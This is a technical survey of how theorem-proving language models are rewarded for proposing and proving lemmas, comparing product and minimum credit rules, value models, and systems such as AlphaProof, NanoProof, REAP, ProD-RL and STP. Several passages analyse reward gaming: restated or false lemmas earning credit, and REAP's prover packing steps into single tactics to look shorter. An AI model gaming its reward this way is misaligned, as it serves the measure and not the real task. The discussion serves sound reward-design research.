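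A standard fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each gap's counts. A gap with no proof in 32 attempts then gets an estimate of 1/34, or about 0.03, instead of 0. But a false lemma also gets 0.03, and it can be the only gap in a proof because any theorem follows from it. A split into three true lemmas, each with a 0.1 chance of being proved per attempt, gets a product of only about 0.002 on average, so the product rule would reward the false lemma about 16 times as much. The minimum works better here because it gives the three true lemmas about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.03 for the false one.

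Trying to disprove lemmas as well as prove them would catch many false ones. The company Harmonic does this in its prover, described in *Aristotle* (2025). The search can try to prove the negation of any single goal, and a proof of the negation rules the goal out.

The cheaper alternative is a value model, which predicts the chance of proving a statement or the resources needed to prove it. Dong and colleagues, for instance, use a product of predicted chances to weight some of their training examples. Jain and colleagues use a language model to make the predictions in their search, and these predictions account for 0.89% of total spending.

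Errors in a value model's estimates carry over into the reward. If it overestimates every chance by 10%, the product for ten lemmas is 2.6 times too high. The minimum is the lowest estimate, so random errors pull it down, especially when there are many lemmas. Errors are most dangerous when the model being trained writes the lemmas, because training then favors hard lemmas that the value model rates as easy. If the value model gives 0.9 to a gap whose real chance of being proved is 0.01, a decomposition with only that gap earns 0.9 under either the product or the minimum.

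Actual attempts can correct such errors. Jain and colleagues count a prediction as a certain number of attempts and average it with the real costs on a logarithmic scale. If the prediction counts as one attempt, a predicted cost of 10 cents and a real cost of 40 cents give a new estimate of 20 cents. A failed attempt has no final cost to average in, so it raises the estimate by a fixed factor. A training reward could use the same correction, but running the attempts would cost money.

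### Measuring credit against the root theorem

Even with exact chances, both the product and the minimum give some credit to a lemma that restates the root theorem. The only gap in the one-gap decomposition is "there is an integer m with n² − 1 = 8m". If the model proves the root theorem with a chance of 0.001, it proves this lemma about as often, so both rules give about 0.001. Even that small reward gets an advantage of 5.6, the same as a lone full proof, if the other 31 attempts in a GRPO group earn 0, perhaps because Lean rejects their sketches.

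The credit should therefore be the improvement over the root theorem's own chance:

$$\text{credit} = \max\bigl(0,\; V(\text{lemmas}) - V(\text{root})\bigr).$$

Here V(root) is the estimated chance of proving the root theorem directly, and V(lemmas) is the product or minimum of the lemmas' estimated chances. The restatement now earns 0, the same as a sketch that Lean rejects. Subtracting V(root) from every reward in the group, including those of the rejected sketches, would leave the advantages unchanged.

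Some rewordings deserve credit. The statement "n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 8" is equivalent to the root theorem, but it suggests a simple proof by checking the odd remainders 1, 3, 5 and 7 in turn. If the model really proves this version more often, the formula rewards the improvement. It also rewards the new wording when the value model rates it higher by mistake, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a tiny mistake into a large advantage. Jain and colleagues face a similar problem in their search, where small differences between estimates are mostly noise. They replace an existing decomposition with a new attempt only if the new attempt's predicted cost is lower by a set factor. A reward could require a similar margin.

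The choice between product and minimum matters here too. Suppose the root theorem is "A and B", and the model has an independent 0.5 chance of proving each half, so its chance of proving the root is 0.25. If the theorem is split into A and B, the product is 0.25 and the split earns no credit, whereas the minimum is 0.5 and the split earns a credit of 0.25. Using the minimum therefore gives credit for a split that a single standard tactic makes automatically.

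### HyperTree Proof Search

Provers that search for a proof one tactic at a time have long used value estimates. The search builds a tree of goals. One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but a tactic succeeds only if every subgoal it leaves is proved. To decide where to search next, the prover estimates a value for each open goal and passes the values up towards the root. When a tactic leaves several subgoals, the prover has to combine their values.

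Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, multiply:

$$v(g) = \prod_{c\,\in\,\text{subgoals}} v(c).$$

A solved goal has value 1, and a goal on which every tactic has failed has value 0. For any other goal, a value model called the critic predicts the chance of a proof. A partial proof with one solved goal and two open goals at 0.1 and 0.5 has value 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The search works on all the open goals of a promising partial proof together. An earlier prover followed only the subgoal that looked hardest, but Lample and colleagues point out that this can miss a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible.

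They assume that subgoals are independent "for simplicity". This assumption can fail when subgoals share a metavariable, a value that the proof has yet to choose. Kripner and Straka (2026) give an example in *NanoProof*: proving 2 ≤ 5 through an unknown number m leaves the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Each is easy to prove alone, but choosing m = 7 for the first makes the second false. Both teams' programs detect such links and keep the linked goals together.

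Other kinds of dependence are harder to detect. Suppose two lemmas in the same attempt need the same trick, and the model finds it in one attempt out of ten. The chance of proving both is 0.1, but multiplying their separate chances gives 0.01. A length limit makes the product too high instead, because a long proof of one lemma leaves less room for the other. The minimum avoids part of this problem because it is always an upper limit on the chance of proving all the lemmas, which can never exceed the chance of proving the hardest one.

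Lample and colleagues also compared two ways of training the critic. In the standard version, an unsolved goal that the search had visited many times got a target between 0 and 1, taken from the search's own estimates. In the "hard" version, every unsolved goal got a target of 0. They ran both in Metamath, an older proof system, and in Equations, a small system they built for mathematical identities. In Equations, the search proved 78.1% of the problems with the standard critic, 65.6% with no critic, and 63.1% with the hard critic, so treating every unsolved goal as a failure was worse there than using no critic. In Metamath, the standard critic's lead over the hard one was at most one percentage point.

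The critic learns from solved goals without any requirement that the search reached a proof of the root. The part of the model that writes tactics normally learns only from successful searches, using the shortest proof of the root theorem. Lample and colleagues compared this with training on proofs of every goal the search had solved:

| Training data for tactics | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
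|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest proofs of the root theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| Shortest proofs of all solved goals | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |
| All proofs of all solved goals | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |

Adding the other solved goals helped in Equations and had mixed effects in Metamath. The comparison groups together goals solved in failed searches and goals on unused branches of successful ones, so it doesn't show whether failed searches are worth learning from. Roundabout proofs did much more harm than goals from outside the final proof, at least in Equations.

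### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), gives each tactic a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. When a proof splits into independent subgoals, its return is the minimum of the subgoals' returns, which is the return of the longest branch. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the sum would be more natural, but they prefer the minimum because it encourages splits into subgoals of balanced difficulty.

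Suppose one tactic leaves subgoals that need 10, 1 and 1 further steps, and another leaves three that need 4 each. Both proofs use 13 tactics in total, so summing over the subgoals gives them equal returns. Taking the minimum over the subgoals instead gives the unbalanced proof a return of −11 and the balanced one −5.

This return also discourages useless lemmas, because each `have` statement is itself a tactic on the main branch. Restating "n is odd" thirteen times would lengthen that branch by 13 steps. Reducing the theorem to a restatement of itself adds a step and leaves the same work to do. However, a long proof of a side lemma lowers the return only by the step for its `have` statement if the main branch is longer still.

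During the search, the program first tries the open subgoal that looks hardest. This saves effort when a decomposition contains an impossible subgoal, because proving the easy parts would then be of little use.

AlphaProof gives no credit for subgoals proved in a failed search. Hubert and colleagues filter out failed attempts and train both the tactic predictions and the value estimates on complete proofs and disproofs. A disproof of the starting statement counts as a success, so false statements are also useful for training. The policy learns to imitate the tactics in these proofs, so the minimum over subgoals affects it only indirectly, by guiding the search towards some proofs rather than others. AlphaProof's results therefore don't show what would happen if a policy's reward were a minimum of estimated chances.

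AlphaProof's developers spent more computing on hard statements instead of rewarding partial progress. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, a statement initially gets 250 search steps per attempt, rising to as many as 16,000 after repeated failures. The main training stage used about 80 million formal statements and the equivalent of one AI chip running for about 80,000 days. AlphaProof then solved 96.3% of the miniF2F test problems with two chip-minutes per problem, and three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

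For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on hundreds of thousands of variants of the target, including simplified versions and proposed lemmas. Proving any variant counts as a success, so the model can learn while the target remains unproved. This resembles adding subgoals to the training problems, except that a separate language model proposes the variants.

### Open versions of the minimum rule

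DeepMind didn't release AlphaProof's code or training data. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof, an open system that follows the same design. A proof's reward is minus the length of the longest branch in its tree, and only successful proofs become training data. Their model has one billion parameters and proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts each. They estimate that this took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing, and about a ninetieth of what HyperTree Proof Search needed for a lower score. The result shows that a small team can train such a prover. It doesn't show that taking the minimum over subgoals is why the prover works, because they didn't compare the minimum with other rules.

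NanoProof has two features that deal with bad lemmas directly. The first rejects a tactic if one of the resulting goals already appears on the path back to the root. In one typical run, this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics. The check compares the text of the goals, ignoring differences in names, order and spacing, so it misses goals that have been reworded.

Second, NanoProof removes unnecessary tactics from a finished proof before training on it. It deletes a tactic, checks whether the proof still works, and repeats. This shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. It can also remove side lemmas from the training data, but the method needs a finished proof to test.

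The interface Kripner and Straka first used didn't run Lean's kernel on each step, and it accepted 12 invalid proofs that their prover found for validation problems. A later version checked the whole unfinished proof after each step, but it rejected valid work on one branch because another branch still had a gap. Their solution is to check only the part each tactic adds. Any scheme that rewards subgoals inside an unfinished proof needs a check of this kind.

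*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a more recent open system, also uses the minimum. Its 1.7-billion-parameter prover, trained on successful searches, proved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (79.9%). On this benchmark, the value estimates mostly made proofs shorter. With them switched off during the search, the prover still solved 193 problems, but its proofs were about one step longer on average.

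Wang and colleagues also found that their prover learned to make proofs look shorter than they were. Between the last two stages of training, the average proof fell from 11.2 steps to 5.2 on problems that both versions solved, but the typical step grew from 23 characters to 66, and Lean took almost three times as long to run it. The prover was packing several operations into one tactic, which counts as a single step. Some of this reflected better-organized proofs, but the number of steps fell faster than the actual work. Taking the minimum protects against padding with easy subgoals, but it can't correct a poor measure of how hard each subgoal is.

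*Aristotle* describes a prover that trains on subgoals from failed searches, which NanoProof and REAP don't do. Its value model trains on unproved and disproved goals as well as proved ones, and Harmonic turns proofs of subgoals into training examples in which the subgoal is the main theorem. When a hard problem remains unsolved, Harmonic retrains the model on the searches from the failed attempts, including attempts at lemmas, and tries again. Harmonic found that the retrained model solved problems that the original couldn't solve with the same amount of search. The gain came from the retraining as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the proved subgoals contributed.

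## Experiments that train on lemmas proved inside failed proofs

Harmonic's retraining on failed searches was one part of a large system, so the contribution of the proved lemmas is hard to isolate. Dong and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a smaller experiment. They used a method called ProD-RL, where ProD stands for Proof Decomposer, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to propose and prove lemmas. They kept proved lemmas as training data even when the root theorem remained unproved. For comparison, they trained another model on the same theorems without letting it propose lemmas.

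### Theorems without their helper lemmas

The theorems come from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a large library of Isabelle proofs. Contributors usually prove several helper lemmas before the main theorem in a file. Earlier experiments let the prover use all of them, which makes the task easier because finding the right lemmas is a large part of the work. Dong and colleagues measured the difference with a model fine-tuned as in those experiments. With the helper lemmas available, it proved 45.7% of randomly chosen theorems within four attempts each. On theorems from files that no training file depended on, it proved 39.7% with the helper lemmas and 35.7% without them.

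To build the training data, a program repeatedly removes from each file the theorems that nothing else left in the file refers to, so main theorems are removed first and their helper lemmas later. This produces a tree for each main theorem, with its helper lemmas below it, and about 104,000 statements in total. The program also inserts the statement of each helper lemma into the human-written proof, between two markers, just before the step that uses it. A model fine-tuned on these proofs learns to state a lemma partway through a proof and continue as if the lemma were available.

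Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llemma, a language model for mathematics, on 312,000 examples. The model's proofs can call Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that searches for the low-level justification of a step, so the model can write steps about as large as those in an ordinary mathematical proof.

### One round of training

The reinforcement learning stage has 20 rounds of 5,000 theorems each. The model begins each proof with a marker indicating whether it will propose lemmas. The program forces it to propose lemmas for the half of the theorems where it is most likely to do so, and for the rest the choice follows the model's probabilities. Whenever the model writes a proof with lemmas, it also writes one without. Each proposed lemma then becomes a theorem for the model to prove, possibly with further lemmas, down to a depth of three.

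Isabelle checks each proof for local correctness, with a limit of ten seconds per step. Two filters then deal with lemmas that are trivial restatements or that the proof doesn't need. After that, the program checks which proofs are globally correct and gives those a reward of 1 and the others 0.

The update doesn't use this reward directly. Each proof becomes a training example with the weight

$$w = \begin{cases}\gamma^{h}\displaystyle\prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i) & \text{if the proof is locally correct,}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

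Here h is the length of the proof, $l_1, \ldots, l_k$ are the lemmas it proposes, and V is a value model trained on the rewards to predict the chance of a globally correct proof. The discount γ is $e^{-0.0005}$, so with length counted in tokens, a 200-token proof keeps 90% of its weight and a 1,000-token proof keeps 61%. Training raises the probability of each proof in proportion to its weight. The training data also include the human-written proofs of the same theorems and examples from earlier rounds.

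Replacing the 0-or-1 reward with a product of predictions reduces noise. Suppose a locally correct proof proposes two lemmas, each with an independent 0.5 chance of being proved. The binary reward would be 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The product is 0.25 every time, which is the same on average. If the predictions are accurate, the weight estimates how likely the decomposition is to become a full proof, with a small deduction for length.

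### Credit for proving a lemma and for proposing it

Suppose the model tries to prove that 8 divides n² − 1 for odd n. It proposes the algebraic lemma and the lemma that k(k + 1) is even, but makes a mistake in the last line of the main proof. It then proves both lemmas separately. The main proof is not locally correct, so its weight is 0. Each lemma still becomes a training example, with its statement as the prompt and its proof as the target. If a lemma's proof takes 100 tokens and needs no further lemmas, its weight is 0.95.

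These examples train the model to prove the two lemmas but don't directly reward it for proposing them, because it proposed them in the failed main proof.

The decomposition can earn credit when the main proof is locally correct but one of its lemmas remains unproved. Suppose the value model gives the algebraic lemma 0.9 and the evenness lemma 0.3, and the main proof's length of 200 tokens contributes a factor of 0.905. The weight is then 0.905 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.24. It depends on the value model's predictions, not on how many lemmas the model proved in that attempt. Adding a lemma cannot raise the weight, because every factor is at most 1.

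Learning to prove lemmas indirectly affects which lemmas the model proposes. As the model gets better at proving a kind of lemma, the value model's predictions for such lemmas should rise, which gives more weight to proofs that propose them. This is reasonable because a locally correct proof is close to a full proof once the model can prove its lemmas.

Each locally correct proof that proposes lemmas also produces a second example, in which the prompt gives the lemmas as known facts and the model practises deriving the theorem from them. This is useful when the lemmas split the theorem into simpler parts. For a one-gap decomposition, the model practises deriving the theorem from a restatement of itself. If the same formula sets the weight, this example gets nearly full weight because it proposes no lemmas. But it doesn't encourage the model to propose the restatement, because the prompt already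 contains it.

### Hindsight experience replay

Dong and colleagues describe their method as a form of hindsight experience replay, a technique from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and used it to train a simulated robot arm with binary rewards to push, slide and lift objects. The paper explains the idea with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns almost nothing from this shot. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

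The algorithm stores each attempt with its original goal and again with one or more goals that the attempt reached, and it recomputes the reward for each copy. This requires a policy that takes the goal as an input and a learning method that can use actions chosen for a different goal.

In a simple test of hindsight replay, a program starts with a row of n bits and has to reach a random target row by flipping one bit at a time. It gets a reward of −1 at every step until it matches the target. Hindsight replay lets the algorithm learn from a failed attempt how to reach the row where that attempt ended. A standard algorithm learned the task only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it learned the task up to 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ possible rows.

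A theorem prover's prompt contains the statement to prove, so the goal is an input to the model. A failed proof attempt that proves a lemma has reached a different goal from the intended one. ProD-RL can train on the lemma without changing the goal afterwards, because the model's prompt was the lemma when it wrote the lemma's proof.

Learning from proved lemmas should work best when the lemmas resemble the theorems that the model can't yet prove, or are useful in proving them. A proof that n² is at least 0, for example, teaches the model very little about divisibility by 8. Near misses are more useful in robotics, where a shot that lands a metre from the net helps a robot learn to reach the net, because similar movements lead to nearby positions.

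Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that hindsight replay worked better with binary rewards than with shaped rewards, which give the robot credit for getting closer to the goal. A bonus for each proved lemma is a kind of shaped reward, while training on the lemma separately is closer to hindsight replay. Their result therefore favors training on lemmas separately. However, distance to the goal is a much better measure of progress than the number of lemmas proved, and a robot arm can't choose its own intermediate goals as a prover can.

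*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a more recent Lean method, applies hindsight to proofs that Lean has already accepted, working backwards from each one to a detailed plan and a coarse proof idea. This avoids having to decide which lemmas in a failed proof are worth learning, but it requires a supply of finished proofs.

### Two filters for bad lemmas

The first filter discards a proof if one of its proposed lemmas directly implies the theorem. Dong and colleagues give the example of a lemma with the same statement as the theorem.

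They don't specify how the program decides what counts as direct. If it compares only the text, "there is an integer m with n² − 1 = 8m" passes the filter. If it lets an automatic tactic try to derive the theorem from the lemma, it will also discard some useful lemmas, including the one in the standard proof that the sum of the first n odd numbers is a perfect square. That proof first shows that the sum is exactly n². This lemma immediately implies the theorem but is easier to prove, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². Knowing only that the previous sum was some perfect square is not enough for this step.

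The second filter removes side lemmas. If a proof remains correct after the program deletes all references to a proposed lemma, the program removes the lemma. This eliminates "n² is at least 0" and most restated hypotheses. A lemma in this set-up must state its own hypotheses, so restating "n is odd" produces the tautology "if n is odd, then n is odd", which a proof rarely needs.

A side lemma can still pass this filter if the proof uses it in a pointless step, such as joining it to a needed lemma and then separating the two again. But the model gains nothing from this, since a lemma that is certain to be proved multiplies the weight by 1 and makes the proof longer.

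The second filter probably matters more for hard side lemmas. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas, each with a predicted chance of 0.5, and also proposes an unnecessary one with a chance of 0.1. Without the filter, the unnecessary lemma would cut the proof's weight to a tenth of what it should be.

Neither filter does much to screen side lemmas in a broken proof. The test for unnecessary lemmas requires a locally correct proof, so the program can't run it when the main proof contains a mistake. Any side lemmas the model proves still enter the training data, whether or not they were necessary.

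### The weight of a near-restatement

Suppose the model has a 0.01 chance of proving the root theorem, and proposes the lemma "n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 8". If this gets past the first filter and is no easier to prove than the theorem, an accurate value model gives it 0.01. The table compares its weight with those of other proofs of the same theorem, using illustrative lengths and chances:

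| Main proof | Length in tokens | Predicted chances of the lemmas | Weight |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Honest split into two lemmas | 200 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Honest split plus an easy side lemma | 230 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.22 |
| Near-restatement | 60 | 0.01 | 0.0097 |
| Near-restatement that the value model overrates | 60 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Honest split with a mistake in the last line | 200 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

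The honest split has about 23 times the weight of the near-restatement. The length discount is so mild that the near-restatement gains little from being shorter. The two would have equal weight only if the value model overrated the near-restatement by a factor of 23, giving it a predicted chance of about 0.23.

Such an error is possible early in training, particularly if the new wording resembles an easy exercise about remainders. It should shrink with time, because the model attempts the proposed lemma and the value model learns from the failures. Likewise, attempts to prove a false lemma always fail, so an accurate value model gives any proof that relies on one a weight close to 0. The value model will presumably take longer to learn to recognize false statements that closely resemble true ones.

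A near-restatement has about a hundredth of the weight of a direct proof of similar length. On a theorem where every other attempt contains a mistake, the near-restatement may be the only proof with any weight, and training will then make it more likely. Subtracting the root theorem's own chance would prevent this, but ProD-RL doesn't do so.

ProD-RL doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group, so it avoids the inflated advantage that GRPO would give a lone near-restatement. The near-restatement keeps its weight of about 0.01 regardless of how the other attempts turn out.

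### Results on three sets of theorems

Dong and colleagues tested four models. Two of them wrote proofs without proposing lemmas, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning. The other two could propose lemmas, again with and without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of theorems that each model proved, within 16 attempts per theorem on the AFP sets and 64 on miniF2F:

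| Model | AFP test | AFP 2023 | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised, no lemmas | 43.4 | 39.4 | 46.3 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no lemmas | 42.4 | 37.7 | 40.6 | 38.9 |
| Supervised, with lemmas | 40.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 | 39.3 |
| ProD-RL | 45.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 39.3 |

The AFP test set has about 4,300 theorems. AFP 2023 has about 2,000, all from files that appeared after Llemma's training data cutoff.

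On the AFP test set, ProD-RL proved 4.7 percentage points more of the theorems than the supervised model with lemmas. More than half of this gain recovered the 2.6 points that the supervised model had lost when it was taught to propose lemmas. Dong and colleagues suspect that proposing correct lemmas is hard enough to distract the model from learning direct proofs. ProD-RL beat the best model that didn't propose lemmas by 2.1 points, or about 90 theorems. That is about twice the standard error if the two results are independent, so it is probably not just luck in the choice of test theorems.

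On AFP 2023, the lead over the same model was 0.1 points, or about two theorems. Dong and colleagues conclude that ProD-RL is less robust when the test theorems differ from the training theorems. Another possible reason is that Llemma had already seen some of the older AFP files, including their helper lemmas, before this training. A model that has to propose lemmas could benefit more from this exposure than one that writes direct proofs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

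The miniF2F problems come from mathematics competitions and differ more from the AFP. ProD-RL proved 101 of the 244 validation problems and 96 test problems, while the supervised model without lemmas proved 113 and 99. Dong and colleagues observed that ProD-RL failed to propose meaningful lemmas for these problems. They suggest that problems at this level may not need a hierarchy of lemmas.

Reinforcement learning on AFP theorems lowered miniF2F scores more without lemmas than with them, so these losses don't show that lemma credit is harmful. On the validation problems, scores after reinforcement learning were 5.7 points lower than after supervised training alone for the model without lemmas, and 3.3 points lower for the model with them. On all four sets, the change in score from supervised training to reinforcement learning was 1.7 to 5.7 points better when the model could propose lemmas.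 This pattern is better evidence for the method than its narrow lead over the best baseline.

Some of the difference may still come from the set-up. The supervised models were trained for two passes over their data, while the reinforcement learning runs began after one. This could explain why the run without lemmas ended slightly below its supervised counterpart, although it also affects the run with lemmas.

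The models with lemmas could also write more text per attempt, because each attempt is a whole tree with a main proof and separate proofs for its lemmas. A theorem counts as proved if any combination of pieces from the 16 trees forms a complete proof. This favors ProD-RL over the models that write a single proof per attempt, though the supervised model with lemmas had the same advantage and still did worse than the single-proof models.

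Most of the gain on the AFP test set came from theorems whose human-written proofs have a depth of at most 2. On deeper theorems, success rates were low with or without lemmas. Dong and colleagues consider those theorems beyond the models' ability. They also limited the trees to depth 2 during testing, so the model could prove a deeper theorem only by finding a flatter proof than the human one. The experiment provides almost no evidence about hard theorems with many lemmas, where partial credit should be most valuable.

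### The lemmas the model proposed

Dong and colleagues report that correct new lemmas made up 37.7% of the replay buffer, the store of examples from which the model trained. They credit these lemmas for much of the improvement. The figure doesn't measure how useful the lemmas were, and it combines lemmas from successful and failed proofs.

They read some of the new lemmas and describe three typical examples, favoring ones that are easy to follow. In one, the theorem gives the size of a set A after adding an element x. The size stays the same if x was already in A and goes up by one otherwise, and the size of an infinite set is infinity. The model proposed one lemma for x in A and one for x not in A, then derived the theorem from them in a single line. The split is correct and useful but easy to find, because the theorem's statement already distinguishes the two cases.

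Another lemma states that if A is a subset of B, then A has at most as many elements as B. The training data already contained it in different notation, with an arrow in place of the keywords for assumptions and conclusions. Dong and colleagues say that such a lemma isn't fundamentally useful for proving new theorems but may help as data augmentation, which means training a model on several versions of the same example. They found this lemma among the new ones, so the 37.7% probably includes rewordings of this kind.

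The last example, from graph theory, is the theorem that the shortest path from a vertex u to itself has length 0. The model proposed and proved the lemma that the shortest path between u and v is no longer than any path connecting them. The main proof failed because of several mistakes, but the lemma still became a training example. Dong and colleagues list it as a new lemma that was not useful to the original proof.

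The lemma is more relevant than that description suggests. The path that starts at u and never leaves it has length 0. If it counts as a path from u to u, the lemma implies that the shortest such path has length at most 0, which proves the theorem. The model seems to have found a good lemma and failed to use it. A filter that kept only lemmas from successful proofs would have discarded this one, while ProD-RL kept it. But ProD-RL would also have kept a proved lemma about an unrelated property of graphs, because it never checks whether a lemma from a failed proof could help.

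The proposed lemmas generally didn't involve complex ideas. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the small model and dataset, and to the fact that many human-written AFP lemmas are about basic facts. The weight formula may also contribute, since it favors lemmas the model can already prove.

### Comparisons missing from the experiment

Dong and colleagues didn't train ProD-RL without the filters, so their results don't show how much either filter contributed. They also don't report how many proofs the first filter discarded or how many lemmas the second removed, so it's unclear how often the model tried restatements. Their additional experiments varied only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the number of training rounds. ProD-RL beat the supervised model with lemmas at every number of rounds they tried, but its score didn't rise steadily and was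 lower after 15 rounds than after 10. These fluctuations are a reason for caution about the 2.1-point lead, which appears to come from a single run.

They also did not compare the product of predictions with a binary weight. They point out that a weight of 1 for globally correct proofs and 0 for all others would turn their method into expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own successful proofs. Expert iteration would still use a proved lemma from a failed attempt, because the lemma's own proof is globally correct, but it would give no weight to a promising decomposition with an unproved lemma. Comparing the two would show whether credit for the decomposition adds anything to credit for the lemmas.

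The most informative missing experiment would remove only the proved lemmas whose root theorem remained unproved. In the existing baseline, the model proposes no lemmas, so it also writes fewer proofs per theorem, gets fewer training examples and is never trained to use a lemma as a known fact. The baseline does train on many human-written helper lemmas, which are among the 104,000 theorems in the training set, so ProD-RL's advantage can't come simply from seeing lemmas as separate problems. It could come from the larger number of examples, from lemmas in successful proofs, or from lemmas in failed ones.

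### Hierarchical proofs in Lean 4

In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop, Gloeckle, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the same combination of lemmas and reinforcement learning in the current version of Lean. They start from the premise that the chance of writing a whole proof correctly falls exponentially with its length.

A simple calculation shows why lemmas help. If a proof has 100 steps and the model has a 98% chance of getting each one right, it writes the whole proof correctly 13% of the time, so it needs 7.5 attempts on average, or about 750 steps. If the same proof consists of ten lemmas with ten steps each, the model proves each lemma 82% of the time, and proving all ten takes about 120 steps, including retries. The calculation leaves out the work of finding and combining the lemmas, but it shows that splitting a proof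 can save work even when no individual step gets easier.

Gloeckle and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can train models to decompose proofs. Writing proofs through lemmas also helped models keep improving past the point where training otherwise plateaued. They attribute this to the model exploring a wider variety of proofs and to the lemmas it generates serving as new training data. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the approach was more sample-efficient than standard whole-proof generation and scaled better.

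This agrees with ProD-RL's advantage over reinforcement learning without lemmas, and extends it to another proof assistant. However, as the calculation shows, lemmas also help at test time, even if training gives them no special credit. A comparison with whole-proof generation measures this benefit together with any benefit from training on the lemmas. The advantage is therefore evidence for the hierarchical approach as a whole, not for any particular rule about lemmas whose root theorem remains unproved.

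According to *Improving and Proving*, MIT CSAIL's announcement of a talk that covered the Lean work, reinforcement learning has encouraged provers to write long and redundant proofs. The talk also presented ProofOptimizer, which shortens finished Lean proofs with a 7-billion-parameter model and a program that removes unnecessary code. It cut proof length by up to 87% on miniF2F and up to 57% on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. Accepted proofs can evidently contain a lot of unnecessary material, so a lemma's presence in a successful proof is weak evidence that the theorem needed it.

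## Experiments that select self-generated theorems by difficulty and relevance

ProD-RL trains on every lemma it proves in a failed proof, even if the lemma is irrelevant to the root theorem. Developers therefore have to decide which proved statements deserve training weight, and this decision arises on a much larger scale in systems that generate their own theorems. In self-play theorem proving, a conjecturer writes new statements (conjectures) and a prover tries to prove them. A conjecturer can fill the training data with trivial statements, just as a prover can pad a proof with unnecessary lemmas, so developers have tried several ways of choosing which conjectures to reward.

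### How STP chooses conjectures

In *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover), Dong and Ma (2025) trained one language model to both propose and prove statements. Dong and Ma, who had both worked on ProD-RL, argue that statements taken from failed proofs speed up training but are probably easier than the theorems in the dataset, so the dataset still limits what the prover can learn. They designed STP to produce harder statements.

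Given a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a library lemma that the proof uses, the model writes a related conjecture. For example, from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every integer n ≥ 1. The conjecture is harder to prove, but its proof uses similar algebra. Some lemmas came up far too often, including the lemma that a square is at least 0, so the program allows each lemma in at most a tenth of the prompts.

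The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. The share that succeed is the conjecture's pass rate. The program then selects conjectures in four steps:

1. It keeps those with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between one and eight successful proofs.
2. It requires the proof to use the lemma from the prompt.
3. It divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and drops the lowest fifth. This targets long, complicated statements with short proofs.
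4. For each unproved theorem in the dataset, it finds the most similar conjecture and adds to that conjecture's weight, up to a cap. Similarity comes from the model's internal representations of the statements.

Dong and Ma added the last step because the conjectures in early runs drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorem was about number theory. In Isabelle, the program also rejects a conjecture if an automatic tool finds it equivalent to the starting theorem.

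These steps determine what the conjecturer learns to write. The prover has a looser rule and learns from correct proofs of any statement with a pass rate below 1/2. STP therefore gives separate credit for choosing a statement and for proving it.

### What the conjectures added

The main Lean experiment used LeanWorkbook, about 89,000 statements that a program had translated from ordinary mathematical text. After 48 rounds, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the LeanWorkbook statements. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.2%. Many of the remaining statements are false because of missing assumptions. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved ones by hand and found only seven provable.

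A separate run in Isabelle shows why the conjectures helped. At one point, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved dataset theorems succeeded, so expert iteration had almost no new proofs to train on. But the prover found proofs for at least 47% of the conjectures.

Dong and Ma also retrained the final Lean model with and without the proofs of conjectures. The table gives the percentage of theorems each version proved within 128 attempts, on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of college-level problems:

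| Training data | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without proofs of conjectures | 58.3 | 17.4 |
| With proofs of conjectures | 61.2 | 19.5 |

Both versions learned from the LeanWorkbook proofs that self-play had found, so the difference of two to three points measures only the value of the conjectures as extra training data. One version trained on all the conjectures and the other on none, so the comparison doesn't show which of the four selection steps mattered. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the full model proved 65.0% of miniF2F and eight of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, two more than the previous best.

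### Theorems reached in failed attempts

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, a program that starts with only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic or group theory. Minimo applies hindsight replay to its failed searches, which produced hundreds of new theorems for it to train on.

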